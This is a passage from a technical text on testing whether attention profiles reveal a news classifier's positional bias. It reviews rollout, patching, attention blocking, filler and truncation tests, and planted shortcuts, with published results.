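Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer classifier that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced one word at a time with an unknown-word token and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. In the last layer, these changes had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the raw attention weights of [CLS] and 0.71 with its rollout weights. Raw weights from the first layer alone reached 0.69, so rollout improved on raw weights from the later layers but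 hardly on those from the first.

They also tested DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT, on classifying the sentiment of film reviews. The correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw last-layer attention and 0.13 for rollout. This test is closer to the newspaper's classifier and its results are much less encouraging, although it covered only 100 texts and did not measure averages by position.

Herasimchyk and colleagues did compare averages by position, in ten left-to-right language models. They replaced the fixed half with a weight for each layer,

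$$\lambda = \frac{\|X + U\| + \|U\| - \|X\|}{2\,\|X + U\|},$$

where $X$ contains the vectors that enter the layer and $U$ is what attention adds to them. If $X$ has length 10 and $U$ has length 2 at a right angle to it, $\lambda$ is about 0.11. Over 12 layers with this value, a token keeps at least 25% of its own content, compared with a guaranteed minimum of 0.02% when $\lambda$ is 0.5.

With these measured weights, the average distance from measured influence was 0.09, the close match described earlier. On this scale, 1 means moving all the influence from one end of the text to the other. With the fixed weight of one half, the distance was 0.60, barely better than ignoring the residual connection. Measuring influence by blanking out each token, instead of using gradients, ranked the methods in the same order.

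They then multiplied the output of every attention layer by 0.8 or 1.2 in six of the models and predicted how influence would shift at the two ends of the text. All 24 predictions were in the right direction, though four of the measured shifts were too small to distinguish from zero. This is good evidence for tracing influence through layers, but not for averaging raw attention weights. The calculation also used the value vectors for the models with rotary encoding, but it used only the mask and the built-in distance penalties for the others.

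### Different weights with the same output

As in the earlier single-layer classifiers, different attention weights can give a transformer head the same output. Suppose a four-sentence article states the same fact in its first and last sentences, and the sentences' value vectors, reduced to one number each, are 1, 0, 0 and 1. Weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give an output of 0.8. Weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 give the same output, but the attention profile would peak at the last sentence instead of the first.

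Brunner and colleagues proved that different attention weights can almost always produce the same output when a text has more tokens than the value vectors have dimensions. BERT's value vectors have 64 dimensions, so for a 512-token article, a row of weights can change in at least 447 independent directions without altering the output or the sum of the weights. Brunner and colleagues call the weights non-identifiable and suggest subtracting the part that doesn't affect the output to get "effective attention". In BERT, this removed the peak on [SEP] in the middle layers, as one would expect for an attention sink. Effective attention also differed more from the raw weights on longer texts. It can be negative, so its values can't be read as shares of a total.

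*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that this analysis skips the step in which queries and keys generate the weights. When that step is included, identifiability also depends heavily on the size of the keys. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) accepts the problem but proposes a different correction, which keeps the weights positive and summing to 1.

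An attention profile accurately describes the weights the classifier computed, even if those weights are non-identifiable. But we cannot tell from the weights alone how much of the profile's shape has no effect on the heads' outputs.

### What happens to the copied content

Two heads can copy opposing content from the opening, so their effects on the score cancel even though the attention from both heads raises the profile. Maiorca and colleagues looked for such cancellation in four trained language models by calculating how each head passes on a small change in a token. The heads' combined effect was at most 17% smaller than it would have been if they had acted in unrelated directions. Measuring each head's effect separately and adding up the results also ranked the source positions almost as the combined effect did, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98. Heavy cancellation is therefore not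 typical. But they measured the size of the whole effect, and heads can still oppose each other on the particular difference that separates "sport" from "business".

Heads also differ in how much they affect the output, so an average can hide what the most influential head attends to, as in the earlier four-head example. Brunner and colleagues cite earlier work that found only a few of BERT's heads to be important, so this could matter a great deal in BERT.

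After each attention layer, the feed-forward network processes the heads' output. Many such networks contain units that output zero below a threshold. If an article's opening adds 1 to a unit's input, the unit activates when the rest of the article puts it 0.5 below its threshold, but still outputs zero when the rest puts it 3 below. The attention weights and value vectors could be identical in both articles.

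### A classifier with 128 known positions

The most detailed comparison of averaged attention with causal effects in a transformer classifier comes from number theory. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) trained 50 small classifiers from different random seeds to classify elliptic curves by rank. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$, which has finitely many rational solutions if the curve's rank is 0 and infinitely many if it is 1.

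The input is a sequence of 128 numbers. At each prime position $p$, the number comes from counting the curve's solutions in arithmetic modulo $p$. The numbers at the remaining positions follow from those at the prime positions, for example $a_6 = a_2 \times a_3$. Position $n$ always holds the same kind of quantity, so a high average weight there has a definite meaning that can be checked against number theory.

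The data contained 62,298 curves, a fifth of which were used for testing. Each network had two layers with four attention heads each, and a [CLS] token. The networks averaged 98.7% accuracy on rank 0 curves and 99.5% on rank 1 curves, and any two agreed on at least 98.8% of the test curves.

Konda averaged the attention from [CLS] to each position over the test curves. In 198 of the 200 first-layer heads, prime positions received more attention than composite ones. In every model, the average over the four first-layer heads was at least 2 times higher for primes than for composites, with a median ratio of 6.5 across models. This coarse reading of the averages was correct, because the prime positions contain all the information in the sequence.

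To test the finer detail, Konda used activation patching on the model whose predictions were most typical of the 50. The method starts with a pair of curves, one of rank 0 and one of rank 1. The network processes both, and the experimenter stores its hidden vectors for the rank-0 curve. It then processes the rank-1 curve again, but with the vector at one position and layer replaced by the stored one. If $\Delta$ is the score for rank 0 minus the score for rank 1, the effect of the patch is

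$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{rank 1}}}{\Delta_{\text{rank 0}} - \Delta_{\text{rank 1}}} .$$

An effect of 0 means that the replacement changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the rank-0 result. For instance, if $\Delta$ is 8 for the rank-0 curve, −7 for the rank-1 curve and −6.49 after patching, the effect is 0.51/15 = 0.034. Averaged over 200 pairs, the first-layer effects at these prime positions were:

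| Position | Patch effect | Attention weight in one first-layer head |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.034 | under 0.01 |
| 13 | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| 19 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 7 | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| 47 | 0.018 | under 0.01 |
| 17 | 0.017 | 0.038 |
| 5 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| 11 | under 0.01 | 0.101 |

Patching position 11, which had the highest attention weight, had little effect. The largest effect came from position 31, which had almost no weight. Three composite positions, 9, 25 and 26, were also among the ten with the largest effects, despite receiving negligible attention. The other seven were prime, although only 31 of the 128 positions are prime, so patching also supports the coarse reading.

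The case against the fine reading has weak points. The weights in the table come from a single head, although positions 11 and 13 also received the most attention across the model's layers. Each effect is small, and the ten largest add up to only 0.20. The effects are also signed, so a position that pushes some pairs towards rank 0 and others towards rank 1 can have an average effect near zero.

Konda analyzed the feed-forward units and found that in one of the most informative, the learned weight on position $p$ closely follows $\log p / p$, a formula from number theory. The number at position $p$ can be as large as $2\sqrt{p}$ before scaling, so the largest possible contribution is proportional to $\log p/\sqrt{p}$. That maximum is about 17% larger for position 11 than for position 31, so the patching results may understate how much the model uses position 11.

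In the same analysis, the heads contributed little directly to the final decision. Each component adds a vector to [CLS], so Konda could split the final score into the components' contributions. The second feed-forward network contributed 7.5 times as much as a typical head, and all heads together accounted for less than 15% of the variance in the score. Those figures leave out the heads' indirect role. A feed-forward network processes each position separately, so all the information about the curve that it used at [CLS] had to arrive through the heads. The feed-forward units then largely determined how much that information affected the score.

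Patching is harder to apply to news because position 31 holds different words in different articles. The two articles used for patching would have to match token for token except in the passage under study.

### Raising attention to function words

In the experiment from the previous section, Dangal and Shakya added a bonus of up to 2 to the attention logits of function words (articles, prepositions and punctuation) in every layer and head of four language models. At the largest bonus, average attention to these tokens rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B.

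Predictions did not improve significantly in GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances and got worse by up to 1.5 points at longer ones, for a net effect near zero. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5 points, but the results for both LLaMA models come from only two random seeds, and the largest loss occurred with the smallest bonus, 0.1. That loss looks more like noise than harm from extra attention. None of the models has more than 3.5 billion parameters.

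The modest rise in average attention can hide large changes in individual heads. A bonus of 2 multiplies a token's weight by about 7.4 relative to tokens without the bonus. This raises the share of attention on function words from 80% to 97% in a head that already favors them, but from 10% to 45% in a head that mostly attends to other words. The intervention may therefore have disrupted heads that normally attend to other words, which could have cancelled out any benefit in other heads.

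Inserting new commas at clause boundaries harmed predictions less than inserting random content words. Dangal and Shakya infer that function words help through what their hidden vectors contain, not through how much attention they receive. This fits the mixing that Brunner and colleagues measured. However, the random words were also inserted at random positions, so placement may explain some of the difference.

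The paper's claim that the fall in attention with distance does not predict retrieval doesn't match its own figures. Between 5 and 80 tokens back, average attention fell by 92% in GPT-2, 90% in LLaMA-3.2-1B and 82% in OPT-1.3B. At 80 tokens, GPT-2 ranked the correct name above three distractors in 10% of trials, LLaMA in 58.5% and OPT in 84%, so retrieval was better in the models whose attention fell less. The models also differ in size and training, so these results can't show that attention caused the difference in retrieval, but they aren't evidence against it.

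### Averaged attention and sensitivity to the input

The strongest evidence in favour of averaged attention comes from Maiorca and colleagues. They compared it with the Jacobian, which contains the derivatives of all a model's outputs with respect to all its input vectors. The Jacobian covers the whole computation, including the feed-forward networks and routes through several layers. For input token $j$, the two quantities are

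$$a_j \propto \sum_{h}\sum_{i} \alpha^{(h)}_{ij}\,\|\tilde{v}^{(h)}_j\|, \qquad J_j \propto \sum_{i} \left\| \frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j} \right\| .$$

The first measure, marginal attention, multiplies the attention token $j$ receives from each head by the length of the vector that head copies from it, then adds up the results over all heads and layers. The second measure adds up how sensitive each output $y_i$ is to the token's input vector $x_j$.

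In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, the average rank correlation between attention and sensitivity over 85 documents was 0.635 with vector lengths included and 0.534 without them. Comparing the attention in one document with the sensitivity in another gave only 0.022, so the agreement depends on the text. The first two correlations are relatively high, since they exceed the median agreement between attribution methods in the comparison that Sarpong and Commey cite.

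We can expect some agreement because, in a single attention layer with fixed weights, the weight multiplied by the vector length is exactly the size of what a head passes on from a token. Routes through several layers complicate this, but Maiorca and colleagues argue that they may contribute less. If successive heads worked in random directions, a second step would shrink the signal to roughly $\sqrt{64/768} \approx 0.29$ of its size in a network with BERT's dimensions. Rollout does not include this reduction. However, trained heads can align with each other, so the argument is only a rough guide.

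Some of the agreement may come from the text rather than from attention. Maiorca and colleagues also measured sensitivity in four Mamba models, which have no attention mechanism, and correlated it with the average attention profile of 67 language models. The correlations were 0.42 to 0.47, compared with 0.50 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. Any good language model seems to depend on many of the same words, so attention can correlate with sensitivity without causing it.

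These correlations also don't validate the shape of a positional profile, because Maiorca and colleagues removed positional trends first. They ranked the tokens, divided each document into 50 bins by relative position, and subtracted the average for each bin. A simplified example with two bins and no ranking shows what this removes:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
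| Attention | 10 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Sensitivity | 3 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Attention minus its bin average | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Sensitivity minus its bin average | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

After the subtraction, attention and sensitivity agree perfectly, even though the first half of the text has 75% of the attention and only 20% of the sensitivity. A correlation of 0.635 therefore supports using averaged attention to compare words in the same part of an article, but not to compare the opening with the ending. The similarity scores of mGTE's reordered documents are better evidence for comparing the opening with the ending, because they kept the effect of position.

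## Testing the suspicion by moving, removing and masking text

A developer who suspects that the newspaper's classifier favours the openings of articles can move text within an article and check whether the label changes. The tests that need the least compute alter only the articles. Others alter the attention weights, and those that need the most compute require training new copies of the classifier. All of these tests can mislead, often because the altered text or network is unlike anything that occurred in training.

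### Moving the deciding passage through filler

The archive doesn't record which sentence decides an article's desk, so the developer can instead use news briefs of about 40 tokens that the classifier labels correctly on their own. The developer inserts each brief into neutral text, such as parking notices, at token 0, 100, 200 and so on, and plots accuracy by position. The total length must stay the same, or the effects of position and length will be confounded. *PosIR* points out that studies typically vary position without controlling for length.

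Since every brief appears at every position, the developer can compare each brief with itself. Suppose that, out of 200 briefs, the classifier gets 50 right only at the top and 10 right only at token 400. Accuracy then differs by 20 percentage points, with a standard error of

$$\frac{1}{200}\sqrt{50+10-\frac{(50-10)^2}{200}} \approx 0.036,$$

or 3.6 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

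In November 2026, Khan and T ran this test on Laya, a ModernBERT-based classifier that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. They used 177 short texts from five tasks: sentiment, hardware failures, urgency, topic, and a mix of questions about departments and customer loss. They compared three versions of the model: the released version, one trained further on 2,818 mostly short texts, and one trained further on the same texts plus 761 longer copies. All their experiments together used 93,275 scored requests.

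In the main experiment, each document had 1,800 tokens, nearly all of them office boilerplate. This is how often each version chose the right answer with an input limit of 2,048 tokens, which was enough for the whole document:

| Version of Laya | Evidence first | After 100 tokens | After 400 | After 800 | After 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 60% | 38% | 40% | 36% | 33% |
| Trained on short texts | 82% | 34% | 38% | 36% | 29% |
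| Trained on long texts too | 84% | 74% | 76% | 71% | 53% |

The released model scored 26.4% when the evidence lay beyond the input limit, which is roughly its score without any evidence. Compared with that baseline, evidence at the start of the text raised the score by about 34 points, but evidence a hundred tokens later raised it by only 12.

Training on short texts raised the score for evidence at the start by 21 points but did not raise it for evidence further down. A test set of short texts would have shown only the improvement.

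The score may also rise again towards the end of a document. In 600-token documents, the released model scored 58% with the evidence at the start, 35% in the middle and 42% at the end, although the difference between the last two could be due to chance. Comparing only the first position with one other would miss any such rise.

### Two passages that disagree

The bankruptcy article is different because its football opening is evidence for the wrong desk. Khan and T also tested such texts by joining two pieces of evidence with different labels. When the pieces were next to each other, the released model predicted the second piece's label in 68% of 80 sentiment pairs and the first's in 32%. With 100 or 400 tokens of boilerplate between them, it predicted each label about equally often. At 900 tokens, with both pieces still inside the limit, it predicted the first piece's label 71% of the time.

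In the test with one piece of evidence, the model favoured the start, but with two adjacent pieces it favoured the later one. A developer who had run only the first test would have wrongly expected the earlier of two adjacent passages to have more influence. For the newspaper, the developer should join a sport brief and a business brief in both orders, so that any difference in their strength cancels out.

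### How filler can mislead

A 40-token business brief inside 800 tokens about parking may no longer be a business article, so a classifier that judges the whole document could be right to change its label. Khan and T's released model scored 79% on evidence without filler, and some of the drop to 60% with filler may reflect this change of topic rather than position. Scores at different positions in the same filler can be compared with each other, but not with the score for the brief alone.

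Accuracy also depended on the kind of filler. With 800 tokens of filler, the released model's accuracy, averaged over positions, was 57% with encyclopedic sentences, 52% with office boilerplate and 42% with texts from Laya's other tasks. The way the texts were joined mattered less, as inserting the evidence between sentences instead of mid-sentence raised accuracy by only about two points.

A classifier may also favor one label when given only filler. On boilerplate without evidence, the released model gave the same answer to the sentiment question 91% of the time. If the newspaper's classifier labels parking notices "sport", sport briefs will seem unaffected by position, because the classifier would label them correctly even if it ignored their text. The developer should run the filler alone and plot a separate curve for each desk.

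### Deleting or swapping the opening

The developer can avoid the problems with filler by swapping the first and fourth paragraphs of each real article and counting how many labels change. Deleting the first paragraph is simpler, but it removes information as well as changing what comes first, as the caption tests in *CLIP Is Shortsighted* showed.

Swapping and deleting paragraphs both need a control, because any disruption can change some labels. If swapping paragraphs one and four changes 12% of labels, and swapping paragraphs three and six changes 3%, the opening accounts for roughly 9 percentage points. For deletion, the control is deleting a later paragraph of the same length. Even swapping doesn't isolate position perfectly, because it can break references between paragraphs.

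Deleting single words makes the text odder still. *LIME-LLM* (2026) gives the example of "The movie was bad" becoming "movie bad".

How often removing or replacing words makes a text abnormal depends on the model. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) removed or replaced important words in short film reviews and counted a review as abnormal if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. For a general-purpose version of the language model Gemma-2b, erasing words made 20–81% of the reviews abnormal, depending on how they chose the words, and replacing words with a mask token made 93–99% abnormal. For a version fine-tuned on the classification task, no replacement method made more than 2.3% abnormal.

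This is fairly encouraging for a fine-tuned newspaper classifier, but fine-tuning might also have made the model worse at recognising odd text, which would produce the same low percentages.

### What the input limit cuts off

Before attributing a drop late in the text to attention, the developer should count the tokens in each article and find the share of articles that exceed the model's token limit. The developer can also replace everything after the limit with nonsense. If any label changes, the developer has misunderstood where the text is cut off.

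Laya's default limit of 512 tokens includes the question and answers, which left room for 444 to 485 tokens of text in Khan and T's five tasks. In the version trained on long texts, accuracy fell from 75% when the evidence was at token 400 to 28% when it was at token 500. When the evidence was cut off, the released model scored 26.4%, slightly below the 27.0% for random guessing.

The model's confidence did not reliably indicate that evidence was missing. The released version's average confidence was 0.57 whether the evidence was inside the limit or beyond it. Khan and T also measured how often the model was less confident on a request with missing evidence than on one with visible evidence. This was 50% for the released version, which is chance level, and only 55% for the version trained on long texts.

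A confidence threshold could even be harmful. If a company accepted only answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 from the version trained on long texts, it would accept answers to 59% of the requests with missing evidence, and 65% of those answers would be wrong. When the evidence was visible, only 18% of accepted answers were wrong, so a check on short texts would make the threshold look safe.

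Laya's software sets a flag whenever it truncates a text, but the flag doesn't show whether the missing part mattered. The evidence was still visible in two thirds of the flagged requests, though that share depends on how Khan and T built the documents. The flag is a good reason to run the article again with a higher limit or in pieces.

Raising the limit from 512 to 2,048 tokens improved the released model by only 6.2 points, averaged over all positions, because the model made poor use of evidence that followed other text. In a separate comparison on long documents, the higher limit raised accuracy from 28% to 33%. Running the model on overlapping windows of 312 tokens and keeping the most confident answer raised it to 40%, but took six to eleven passes per document.

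### Blocking attention to chosen positions

Moving and swapping show whether position matters, but not whether the attention in the profile is responsible. To test that, the developer can leave the article unchanged and block part of the attention:

$$e_{ij}^{(\ell)} \leftarrow -\infty \qquad \text{for } i \in Q,\; j \in B,\; \ell \in L .$$

Here $B$ contains the positions to hide, $Q$ the positions that may no longer attend to them, and $L$ the chosen layers. After the softmax, the blocked weights are zero and the others grow so that the total is still 1. If the opening had 40% of a head's weight, each remaining weight rises by a factor of 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Any change in the label could come from the missing opening or from the extra weight elsewhere.

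If $Q$ contains only the pooling token, blocking its attention to the opening tests the direct route from the opening to the label. Extending $Q$ to every token outside the opening, and blocking in all layers, also stops later words from passing on the opening's content.

It helps to hide the misleading passage and the correct one in turn. Wu, Kim and Akata (2026), in *From Drop-off to Recovery*, did this with a model that processes images and text. Where the model confused two classes, such as ceiling and sky, hiding the wrongly labelled patches sped up the correction of the errors, and hiding the correctly labelled patches made the errors worse. If the football opening is what misleads the newspaper's classifier, hiding it should move the bankruptcy article's label towards "business", and hiding the court ruling should not.

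### Blocking in Laya

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) used attention blocking to find a different shortcut in Laya. Each answer in Laya's input has a name and a description, with a pooling token in front. After Khan and colleagues moved each name onto another answer's description, a fine-tuned version of the model followed the name instead of the correct description on 66.9% of 320 questions.

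Blocking each pooling token's attention to its own answer's name in four of the 28 layers cut the shortcut rate to 16.2%. Accuracy with the original names barely fell, from 90.3% to 90.0%. Blocking the pooling tokens' attention to the question, the other answers or the text, also four layers at a time, changed the shortcut rate by less than 6 points. Copying in stored vectors from an unaltered input, a form of activation patching, pointed to the same middle layers.

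Khan and colleagues also compared the effect of blocking with the average attention on the names. Across 13 groups of layers, the rank correlation was 0.73, though the groups overlap and so provide fewer than 13 independent points. Average attention was therefore a fair guide to which layers to test. Across 448 individual heads, the correlation between a head's attention to the names and the effect of removing it was 0.01, so a head's attention did not predict its importance.

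In one control, blocking the pooling tokens' attention to the text in all 28 layers left accuracy at 90.3%. The text's content must have reached the decision by another route, such as the words of the answers, which could still attend to the text, or the two extra layers that Laya applies at the end. A positional profile of the blocked weights could have misled readers, because it would have described attention the model did not need.

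### Choosing fair controls

A label that changes when the developer hides the opening may change just as often when the developer hides anything else. The comparison should therefore use many random sets of positions, with the same number of tokens and roughly the same total attention as the opening. If $b$ of $R$ random sets have at least as large an effect as the opening, the chance of such a result under random selection is about

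$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}.$$

With 20 random sets, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048. With 250 sets it is 0.004.

Kadir and Sonntag (2026) showed in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* why using only one random set can mislead. In a model that answers questions about images, they redirected the attention of groups of 100 heads and measured how much this changed the probability of the correct answer. Random groups from the same layers had effects between −0.34 and +0.84, so almost any chosen group could look effective or useless depending on which random group it was compared with. None of the 12 groups they had selected for their attention patterns clearly beat the random ones.

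Hiding the whole image from the heads gave a clearer result. Two of the 12 selected groups had larger effects than all 250 random groups. Matching the random heads by their attention to the image, as well as by layer, did not remove these effects.

Another risk is damaging the model's general performance. When Khan and colleagues removed the 80 heads that contributed most to the name shortcut, the shortcut rate fell from 75% to 29% on question types they had not used to choose the heads. But accuracy on unaltered questions also fell, from 90% to 42%, so those heads clearly contributed to much more than the shortcut. For the newspaper, the developer should check that the classifier still labels articles correctly when the opening is blocked and the evidence comes later.

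The first position needs separate treatment because it may be an attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports that removing the start token from a language model trained with it eliminates the sink and greatly reduces performance. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (2025) never masks [CLS] in its tests on image models because doing so causes an extreme drop in accuracy. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) uses a safer design that hides every token except the first and the current one, to keep the model working reasonably normally. The newspaper's developer can likewise leave the sink visible and hide the rest of the opening.

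### Retraining with the evidence moved around

Balanced training, which more than halved the PSI in most of the comparisons by Yu and colleagues, can also help test where a classifier's dependence on position comes from. If a new copy trained on balanced articles no longer depends on position, the original training data probably caused the dependence. If it still does, the base model or the architecture is a more likely cause. Either way, the result describes only the new copy, and the developer needs several training runs to rule out chance.

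Khan and T's training on long texts was a partial version of this. They placed existing short texts at random positions in 100 to 900 words of office boilerplate. Compared with training on short texts only, this raised accuracy on visible evidence by 27.6 points, and as expected it did nothing for evidence beyond the limit. The benefit depended on the filler in the test:

| Filler in the test | Short-text training, 800 tokens of filler | Long-text training, 800 tokens of filler | Average gain over all amounts |
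|---|---|---|---|
| Office boilerplate | 55% | 76% | +19.2 points |
| Encyclopedic sentences | 62% | 80% | +13.2 points |
| Neutral texts from the sentiment task | 53% | 73% | +18.2 points |
| Texts from other tasks | 44% | 44% | −2.0 points |

The last row matters most for the newspaper. In the bankruptcy article, the text around the court ruling is football news, which looks like the classifier's normal input. A classifier trained on briefs surrounded by parking notices could produce an excellent curve when tested with parking notices as filler, but still label this article "sport". Paragraphs from other news stories would be better filler, provided the label still fits the whole text.

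The gain also shrank beyond the length used in training. Khan and T trained this version with a limit of 1,024 tokens. Its accuracy was about 74% when the evidence was at tokens 100 to 800, but 53% when it was at tokens 1,000 and 1,500. They did not train a version with the same number of extra short texts, so some of the benefit could come from the additional training.

A retrained classifier can pass the behavioural test and still contain the old mechanism. Khan and colleagues trained another version of Laya on examples with altered answer names, including names moved onto the wrong descriptions. This version followed the name in only 10.9% of conflicts, against 58.8% for the ordinary fine-tuned version. But when they blocked its attention to the descriptions, the rate rose back to between 56% and 58%, so the model was still using the names, but the descriptions had outweighed them.

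The improvement was also smaller on unfamiliar questions. Two models were trained without two of the question types. The one trained on altered names followed the name in 9% of conflicts on familiar types and 27% on the new ones, so the test is worth repeating when a newspaper adds a desk or starts sorting readers' letters.

### Planting a shortcut on purpose

These tests don't show whether an attention profile alone would have exposed the problem. To find out, the developer can train a copy of the classifier with a known shortcut and check whether its attention profile reveals it. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues developed this approach in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) to evaluate methods that highlight important words.

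Bastings and colleagues added special tokens to some training texts and let those tokens determine the label. In one version, the label depended on the order of two tokens, so neither token was informative alone. The altered texts made each dataset 20% larger. They then tested two models on new texts that all contained the shortcut. BERT trained with the shortcut scored at least 99.7%, and the model trained on the original data scored 50%, which is chance. These results showed that the first model had learned the shortcut and that nothing else in the texts indicated the label. The first model's accuracy on ordinary texts fell by no more than 0.6 points on average.

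Bastings and colleagues left out positional rules, partly because people would struggle to recognise one from a dozen highlighted words. A profile might make such a rule easier to recognise because it averages over many texts. To plant a preference for openings, the newspaper's developer could train a copy of the classifier on articles that join half of a sport article to half of a business article, labelled with the first half's desk. Some joined articles should come from a single desk, so that the copy can't use the join itself as a clue. On new mixed articles, the copy should score close to 100%, compared with about 50% for a classifier with no preference for either half.

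The comparison is a second copy trained to follow the last half of the text. If the attention profile peaks at the start in the first copy and at the end in the second, it can reveal a strong shortcut in this architecture. If the two profiles look the same, a peak at the start in the real classifier is almost no evidence of a shortcut.

By training several copies with the planted preference for openings and several balanced ones, the developer could also roughly estimate how often each kind has a front-loaded attention profile, instead of guessing.

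A planted shortcut is usually cleaner than a natural one, so a profile that reveals it could still miss a weaker one. The developer should repeat the test with fewer altered articles, because a classifier can learn a shortcut from very few examples. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) planted actors' names as clues in film reviews. When 1% of the training reviews contained the clue, the classifier misclassified every review in which the actor's name contradicted the sentiment, and even 0.1% had a significant effect.

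### Gradients and deletions as a second opinion

Training extra copies takes time, and a developer may prefer to compare the attention profile with a profile from another method. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* builds one from layer conductance, which measures how much the vector at each position contributes to the output $f$:

$$C_\ell(s) = \sum_d \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_{\ell,s,d}}\, \frac{\partial h_{\ell,s,d}}{\partial t}\, dt .$$

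The input changes gradually from a blank at $t=0$ to the real text at $t=1$. The first factor is the output's sensitivity to component $d$ of the vector at position $s$ in layer $\ell$, and the second is how fast that component changes as $t$ increases. The researchers moved a ten-word window through each text one word at a time, so the same words appeared at all ten positions in the window. A developer could do the same with blocks of an article.

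The profile has to come from an early layer. In the last layer of the language models tested, all the importance fell on the final word, where those models compute their prediction. In a BERT classifier, it would all fall on [CLS], whichever part of the article the information came from.

Attribution methods can also have positional biases of their own. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained BERT and ModernBERT classifiers on sequences of 20 tokens in random order with random labels, so there was nothing to learn. One dataset contained only full stops and commas, another contained 20 different punctuation marks, and the third mixed the words "table" and "the" with full stops. Each had 8,000 training sequences. They trained both models ten times on each dataset and, as expected, the models performed at about chance level.

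Kamp and colleagues recorded which token each of six attribution methods ranked highest in every test sequence. Without any bias, all 20 positions should rank highest equally often. They measured how far each method departed from this with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for an even spread to 1. For BERT on full stops and commas, the distance was 0.53 for the plain gradient, 0.23 for LIME and 0.11 for integrated gradients, which averages gradients between a blank input and the real one. A method would get about 0.53 if it picked one position 60% of the time and split the remaining 40% evenly among the other 19.

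The plain gradient was usually the most biased method, but the results depended heavily on the model and the data. With ModernBERT, the plain gradient's distance was 0.66 on full stops and commas and 0.05 on the 20 punctuation marks. The direction of the bias also varied. In ModernBERT, the plain gradient strongly favoured the first token on full stops and commas, while BERT's attributions leaned more towards the end. A developer who checked a front-loaded ModernBERT profile against plain gradients could therefore get a second front-loaded profile even if the classifier had learned nothing.

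Kamp and colleagues attribute much of this to the methods. The methods gave different results for the same trained networks, so the networks can't be the only source. Their attribution isn't quite proven, though, since a network trained on noise may still respond more strongly to some positions than to others. Two standard checks of faithfulness, which measure how the prediction changes when the top token is removed or kept alone, gave values near zero for nearly every method and did not single out the plain gradient.

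The bias was smaller when the models had something to learn. Kamp and colleagues also trained them to recognise statements about causes, using three-sentence texts in all six possible sentence orders. Both models had F1 scores above 0.98. BERT's attributions still leaned slightly towards the last sentence, particularly in texts without causal statements. For ModernBERT on causal texts, the distance from an even spread was 0.11 with one attribution method and 0.01 with another.

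Attributions may have a more basic weakness on news text. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh masked the words that each method ranked highest and had a second language model fill the gaps to change the label. On film reviews, this took about 30% of the words when the plain gradient ranked them and about 43% when the ranking was random. On AG News, it took about 44% with either ranking. The researchers stopped at 50%, which hides some of the difference, but the result is still poor for text so close to the newspaper's.

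A sensible precaution is to train a copy of the classifier on shuffled labels and compute the same attribution profile for it. If the copy's profile also peaks at the start, the peak in the real classifier's profile is not evidence that it learned to favor that position. Agreement between two attribution methods is stronger evidence when both give flat profiles for the copy trained on shuffled labels.

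### Combining the profile with the behaviour

Before deciding what to do, the developer should estimate how much the dependence lowers overall accuracy. If accuracy is 20 points lower when the evidence comes late, and 5% of the newspaper's articles have late evidence, overall accuracy falls by only 1 point. For letters of complaint, where the evidence might come late in 60% of cases, it would fall by 12 points.

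In the table, "front-loaded" means the profile still peaks at the start after correcting for sinks and informative openings. "Depends on position" means moving or swapping text changes the labels more than the control edits do.

| Profile | Labels | What it means | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-loaded | Depend on position | The attention may be one cause of the preference, but both could also have a common cause. | Block attention to the opening and compare with random positions. Balance the training data, then repeat the moving test. |
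| Front-loaded | Do not depend on position | The peak probably comes from a remaining sink, or from heads with little effect on the label. | Leave the classifier alone. Repeat the moving test with longer articles and with other news as filler. |
| Flat | Depend on position | The cause lies outside the profile, for example in truncation, in layers or heads that the average hides, or in later tokens that carry the opening's content. | Check the input limit first, then plot separate layers and heads. Balance the training data even if the route remains unknown. |
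| Flat | Do not depend on position | There is no sign of a preference at the lengths and with the filler tested. | Use the classifier, and repeat the moving test after retraining or when the kind of document changes. |
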